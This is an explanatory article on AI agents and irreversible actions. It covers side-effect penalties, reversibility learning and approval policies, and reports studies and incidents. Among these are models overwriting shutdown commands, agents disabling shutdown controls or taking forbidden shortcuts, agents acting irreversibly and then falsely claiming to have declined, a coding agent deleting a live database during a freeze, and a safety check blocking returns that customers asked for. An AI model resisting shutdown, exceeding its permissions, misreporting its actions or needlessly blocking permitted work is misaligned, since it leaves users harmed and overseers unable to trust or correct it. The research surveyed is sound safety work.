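One party can have more power without the other having less. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept anything the others suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. But when two parties want different things and neither will give way, more power for one usually means less for the other.

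### What language models do

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a well-known shutdown test in which researchers gave language models a series of math problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a later analysis that attributed much of this behavior to ambiguous instructions and the wording of the prompt.

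One study tested ten models as agents on seven office-style computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the controls that were about to shut down a machine, or taking another team's budget without approval. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none.

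When the official procedure could not work, use of the forbidden shortcut rose from 4 to 37 runs out of 210. Describing the task as critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8 percent of runs if it was useful and in less than 1 percent if it was not. These differences suggest that the agents were mostly trying to finish the task, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. The tasks were short and had no irreversible consequences outside the test, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it had a lot to lose from shutdown.

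In other tests, agents closed off options by mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Agents' ability to hold back was largely independent of their skill at the tasks. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that models often recognize a destructive command as dangerous when asked about it, but may still run it when working as agents.

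*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice that an apparently harmless step is irreversible. In its puzzles, an agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it had read had to stay true, so reading the wrong record could make the necessary change impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 played perfectly without this rule, but with it, they and an older model, GPT-4o-mini, read the wrong record in a quarter to three-quarters of games.

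For the three newer models, a one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. The models could figure out which options they would lose by reading a record, but they did so reliably only when every record carried the reminder.

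## Building AI agents that avoid actions they cannot undo

Designers can change what an agent gains from an irreversible action, teach it to recognize such actions, or put a check between the agent and its tools. Researchers tried the first two approaches mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Recent work on agents built on language models concentrates on the third.

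A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may break a vase in its path if the reward function leaves the vase out. The designers can correct the reward function afterward, but the vase stays broken. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues that an agent should stay able to pursue many other goals, because this will often keep it able to pursue the correct one. The agent is in the same position as the planner in the valley, and the designers' correction plays the role of the new information.

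### Two side-effect penalties

A side-effect penalty changes the agent's reward from *r* to *r* − β*d*, where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how much the agent has changed what it can still reach or achieve, and β is the weight the designer gives to this change. The simplest choice for *d* is 1 if the agent can no longer return to its starting state and 0 if it can. This fails when the task itself is irreversible, because *d* cannot rise above 1 however much more damage the agent does. For example, once a robot making an omelette has broken the first egg, setting fire to the kitchen does not increase the penalty.

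Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made the penalty depend on how much the agent loses:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ max{*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0}

The sum covers all *n* states *s*. *R*(*c*, *s*) measures the agent's ability to reach *s* from its current state *c*. It is 1 if the agent is certain to get there and 0 if the agent cannot, and it can include a discount for distance. *R*(*b*, *s*) measures the same ability from a baseline state *b*, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

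Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions:

*d* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary function *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designer can generate the auxiliary functions at random.

The table shows all three penalties for the robot in the hall. The robot can stay there, go through a one-way door to two connected rooms, or slide down a chute to the cellar. The last column assumes that the robot hardly discounts future rewards and that there are many auxiliary functions with independent rewards between 0 and 1.

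| Robot's move | Loss of starting state | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go through the door | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Slide down the chute | 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Only the first penalty is the same for the door and the chute. The last column shows the proportional fall in POWER, from 0.80 in the hall to 0.67 in the rooms or 0.50 in the cellar.

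Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. Both routes make the exact starting arrangement unreachable, so the simple penalty was the same for each and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the longer one.

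Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, where they had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling their own off switch, undoing a rescue, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that planned ahead and used 30 random auxiliary functions passed all five tests. An agent with the original relative reachability penalty disabled the off switch and undid the rescue.

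The agent disabled its off-switch because the penalty counts only lost options, and staying on loses none compared with being shut down. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, so escaping shutdown incurs a large penalty. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also stop an agent from making improvements that people want. The protection also depends on looking far enough ahead. A version that compared only single steps still disabled the switch, because an agent that didn't disable it at one step could do so at the next.

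### Choosing the baseline

Any such penalty needs a baseline, and each of the three that researchers have tried causes its own kind of failure.

| Baseline | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent blocks changes made by others | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work | It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to break |
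| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores damage already under way | It leaves a door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

With the first baseline, the agent receives a penalty for every state that becomes unreachable, whoever caused the loss. Once a customer eats the sushi, the agent can't return it to the belt, so the agent has a reason to stop the customer from eating it. The second baseline removes this reason, but it penalizes the agent for as long as the vase it rescued stays intact, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

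The third baseline, which both teams adopted, penalizes each action once. To catch delayed effects, it has to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use the open door to show that this is not enough. An agent that must go out is penalized for endangering the vase when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty. They therefore went back to the second baseline.

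Doing nothing can also be a harmful default. In the 2018 paper's example of a self-driving car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Almost any other damage appears negligible when compared with that crash.

### Which penalties approximate an option value

The 2020 paper starts from the reason that side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. It adds a reward for being able to complete an unknown future task:

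*r*ₐ = β*D* Σ *F*(*i*) *V*ᵢ

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be to reach state *i*, and *V*ᵢ is how well the agent could do that from its current state. *D* is 1 when the current task ends; otherwise, it is the small probability that the task ends at this step.

This method is the closest of these to an option value, because it averages the best the agent could do once it knows the task. Suppose the robot's next task is equally likely to be in any of the four places. The robot can always complete the task from the hall, half the time from the rooms, and a quarter of the time from the cellar. If it had to choose a place to stay before knowing the task, it would succeed a quarter of the time wherever it started. The quasi-option value is the difference, which is 3/4 in the hall, 1/4 in the rooms and zero in the cellar. Going through the door reduces it by 1/2 and taking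 the chute reduces it by 3/4, the same as the relative reachability penalties in the table.

The match depends on every place being equally likely to matter. If the next task could only be in one of the two rooms, going through the door would lose nothing, but relative reachability would still penalize it by 0.50. Relative reachability penalizes all lost states equally unless someone weights them by importance. Attainable utility preservation can reflect importance through its auxiliary functions, but it penalizes new options, which no measure of option value does.

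Without a baseline, the future-task agent took the sushi in every episode, because it was rewarded for keeping options that would disappear once the customer ate the sushi. Using an agent that had done nothing as the baseline solved this. In a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, the agent with the simple reversibility reward trapped both boxes, while the future-task agent trapped neither. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the future-task reward was less reliable, trapping an average of 0.5 of the two boxes. In a larger puzzle with three boxes, where the exact calculation ran out of memory, it trapped an average of 1.0.

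None of these methods calculates how much caution is worth. Economists calculate option value from probabilities and stakes, but Krakovna and colleagues used the largest weight β that still let the agent finish its task. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with a weight above 1 never reached the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent is running to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen limit.

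An agent that correctly modeled what it would learn later would need no penalty for irreversible actions. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, cites Arrow and Fisher, and Dixit and Pindyck, to argue that systems built to maximize expected value commit too early. This is true of a system that ignores the choices it can make later. The planner who valued preservation at 14 also maximized expected value, but waited because the calculation included the later choice.

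### Learning what can be undone

The penalties above assume that the agent can work out which states it can reach. A robot in the real world has to learn this. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one to do a task and one to return to the start. Before each action, the agent estimates how well the second policy could recover from it. If the estimate is too low, the agent goes back to the start instead. As the second policy improves, the agent can safely explore more.

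In a small gridworld, raising the chance of recovery required before an agent could act from 0 to 40 percent cut the number of times a person would have had to reset it by 78 percent, without slowing learning. In a simulation of a robot running near a cliff, this method needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training. It is better suited to training than to deployment, because it would also block an irreversible step that the task required.

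In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues found a way to estimate whether a change is reversible without trying to undo it. They trained a model to put pairs of events from the agent's experience in chronological order. If a whole glass always comes before a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. If a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, the change is probably reversible. The method can misclassify a reversible change as irreversible if the agent has never reversed it, as with a robot that has only ever walked from one room to another.

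*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for considering only events close together in time, which misses longer routes back to an earlier state, and for using the same threshold everywhere. It instead keeps a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state within a set number of steps. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent uses a reversibility classifier to recognize when it may be stuck and need human help.

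### Language-model agents that act too soon

An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a program that sends email or changes a database. Nobody can list all the states it might reach, and it rarely gets to practice on the real system. Avoiding actions it cannot undo therefore depends largely on whether it can tell from the situation when to hold back.

*AgentAbstain*, released in July 2026, measures this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail. In one the agent should act, and in the other something is missing, contradictory or dangerous, so it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent.

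Seventeen models scored between 33.0 percent (GPT-4o) and 59.5 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4 percent. On average, they were right on 81 percent of the tasks that called for action but on only 59 percent of those that called for restraint. They were no better at holding back on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only asked for information. Models released since then may do better.

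Agents acted and then claimed to have declined in 115 of the runs in which they should have held back, or 2.6 percent. For GPT-5.1, the rate was about 10 percent on tasks that would change something. Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Falsely claiming to have declined makes the damage worse, because the user has no reason to start repairing it while repair is still possible.

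Agents have made such mistakes outside the laboratory. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be rolled back, but he managed to recover the data. It had misjudged both whether to act and whether the action was reversible. Replit's chief executive then promised to separate development databases from live ones, which would protect the data even if the agent's judgment did not improve.

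### Rating actions before an agent takes them

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, explain why the tools matter so much. When a user changes an instruction halfway through a task, the agent can discard its notes and plans, but it cannot take back a settled payment, however good its planner is. The remedies are to give tools an undo function or to leave irreversible steps until late in the task. In their tests with simulated tools, an agent that went back only to the first step that conflicted with the new instruction did as well as one that started over, and wasted about a fifteenth as many steps.

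An outside check can also block a step before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo a proposed action. The system scores each undo step from 0 to 1, using relations that a person has written for each tool. An exact undo scores close to 1, an undo with a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the person who wrote the relations gives an undo step a confidence of 0.95 and the step loses 10 percent of the value, it scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The system refuses any action that scores below 0.80.

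Kang and colleagues tested the system with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. The gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions, because in one airline test a stripped-down version that refused nearly every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. On the shop tasks, one model's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21, probably because the system blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for. Task reward does not measure how much harm the system prevented.

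A rule based on reversibility alone leaves out the benefit of going ahead, as the losses at the shop show. An irreversible action can be exactly what the user wants.

In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi take a simpler approach. They sort 536 tools that agents use into five classes and suggest a policy for each class.

| Class | What can be undone | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
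| R0 | The tool changes nothing | 333 | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the old state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step at a known cost leads to an acceptable state | 18 | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 | Never act alone |

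The registry's ratings are draft judgments that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Because Sufi was a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions, the comparison doesn't measure accuracy or test whether independent reviewers would agree. Many of the differences arose because the definitions were unclear, for example about whether a change counts as irreversible once someone outside may have received a notification.

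A tool's name may also not be enough to classify it as reversible. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a richer editor.

### When restoring the old state destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether a saved copy makes an edit fully reversible. They had an agent edit a file, in some cases added a later change by someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Each result was the same for all four versions of the file.

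| Later change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

The same thing happened with a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state. A check that compared only the original and final states would have passed this as a perfect recovery, even though the other person's row was lost.

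This is the same mistake as using the starting state as the baseline for a penalty, because both treat the past as the right state of the world and other people's changes as damage. An action can also become harder to undo over time. An agent's edit may be easy to undo for an hour but hard once a colleague has built on it, so checking an action promptly is more useful than checking later.

### When an agent should stop and ask

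A person who approves an action can prevent a mistake, but the interruption takes time. Let *p* be the probability that the action is a mistake, *q* the probability that the person would catch it, *L* the loss that would remain after the best available repair, and *c* the cost of the interruption, including the delay. If the person never rejects a good action, the agent should ask when

*pqL* > *c*

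This is Bernanke's rule, except that the agent asks a person a question instead of waiting a year. Reversibility affects *L*, because a mistake that costs little to repair causes little loss. In the invented examples below, an interruption costs $2 and the person catches 80 percent of mistakes.

| Action | Chance of a mistake | Loss after repair | Expected loss avoided by asking | Better choice |
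|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved copy | 5% | $10 | $0.40 | Act |
| Send a routine email | 1% | $50 | $0.40 | Act |
| Book a flight with a $100 cancellation fee | 5% | $100 | $4 | Ask |
| Delete the only copy of a customer database | 0.1% | $1 million | $800 | Ask |

The agent should ask only about the flight, even though the email is the irreversible action. A policy based on the five classes would require approval for every email to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reversibility does not replace a judgment of how serious a mistake would be.

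Asking for approval too often can cost more than it saves. In a test on records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, the policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an interruption. At $2 each, the requests would cost about $3 per run, so they would have to prevent at least that much expected loss. If people also begin to approve requests without reading them, *q* falls. At 30 percent, asking about the flight would avoid only $1.50 of expected loss, less than the $2 it costs to ask.

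Making an action reversible can be cheaper than asking a person every time. Suppose a tested backup would reduce the loss from deleting the database to $1,000. Asking would then avoid only $0.80 of expected loss, so the agent could go ahead without asking. Without the backup, a person would still miss a fifth of the mistakes when asked, leaving an expected loss of $200, so it would be worth paying up to about $200 for the backup.

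The agent's own estimate of *p* is the hardest input to trust. In *AgentAbstain*, when the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74 percent of the agents' failures came after a tool's output had already included the sign. As in the off-switch game, an agent that is wrongly confident will not ask. For the database without a backup, acting alone is justified only if the chance of a mistake is below one in 400,000, and a test of a few hundred tasks cannot establish that level of reliability. For losses of this size, designers should have software outside the agent require a person's approval, however confident the agent is.
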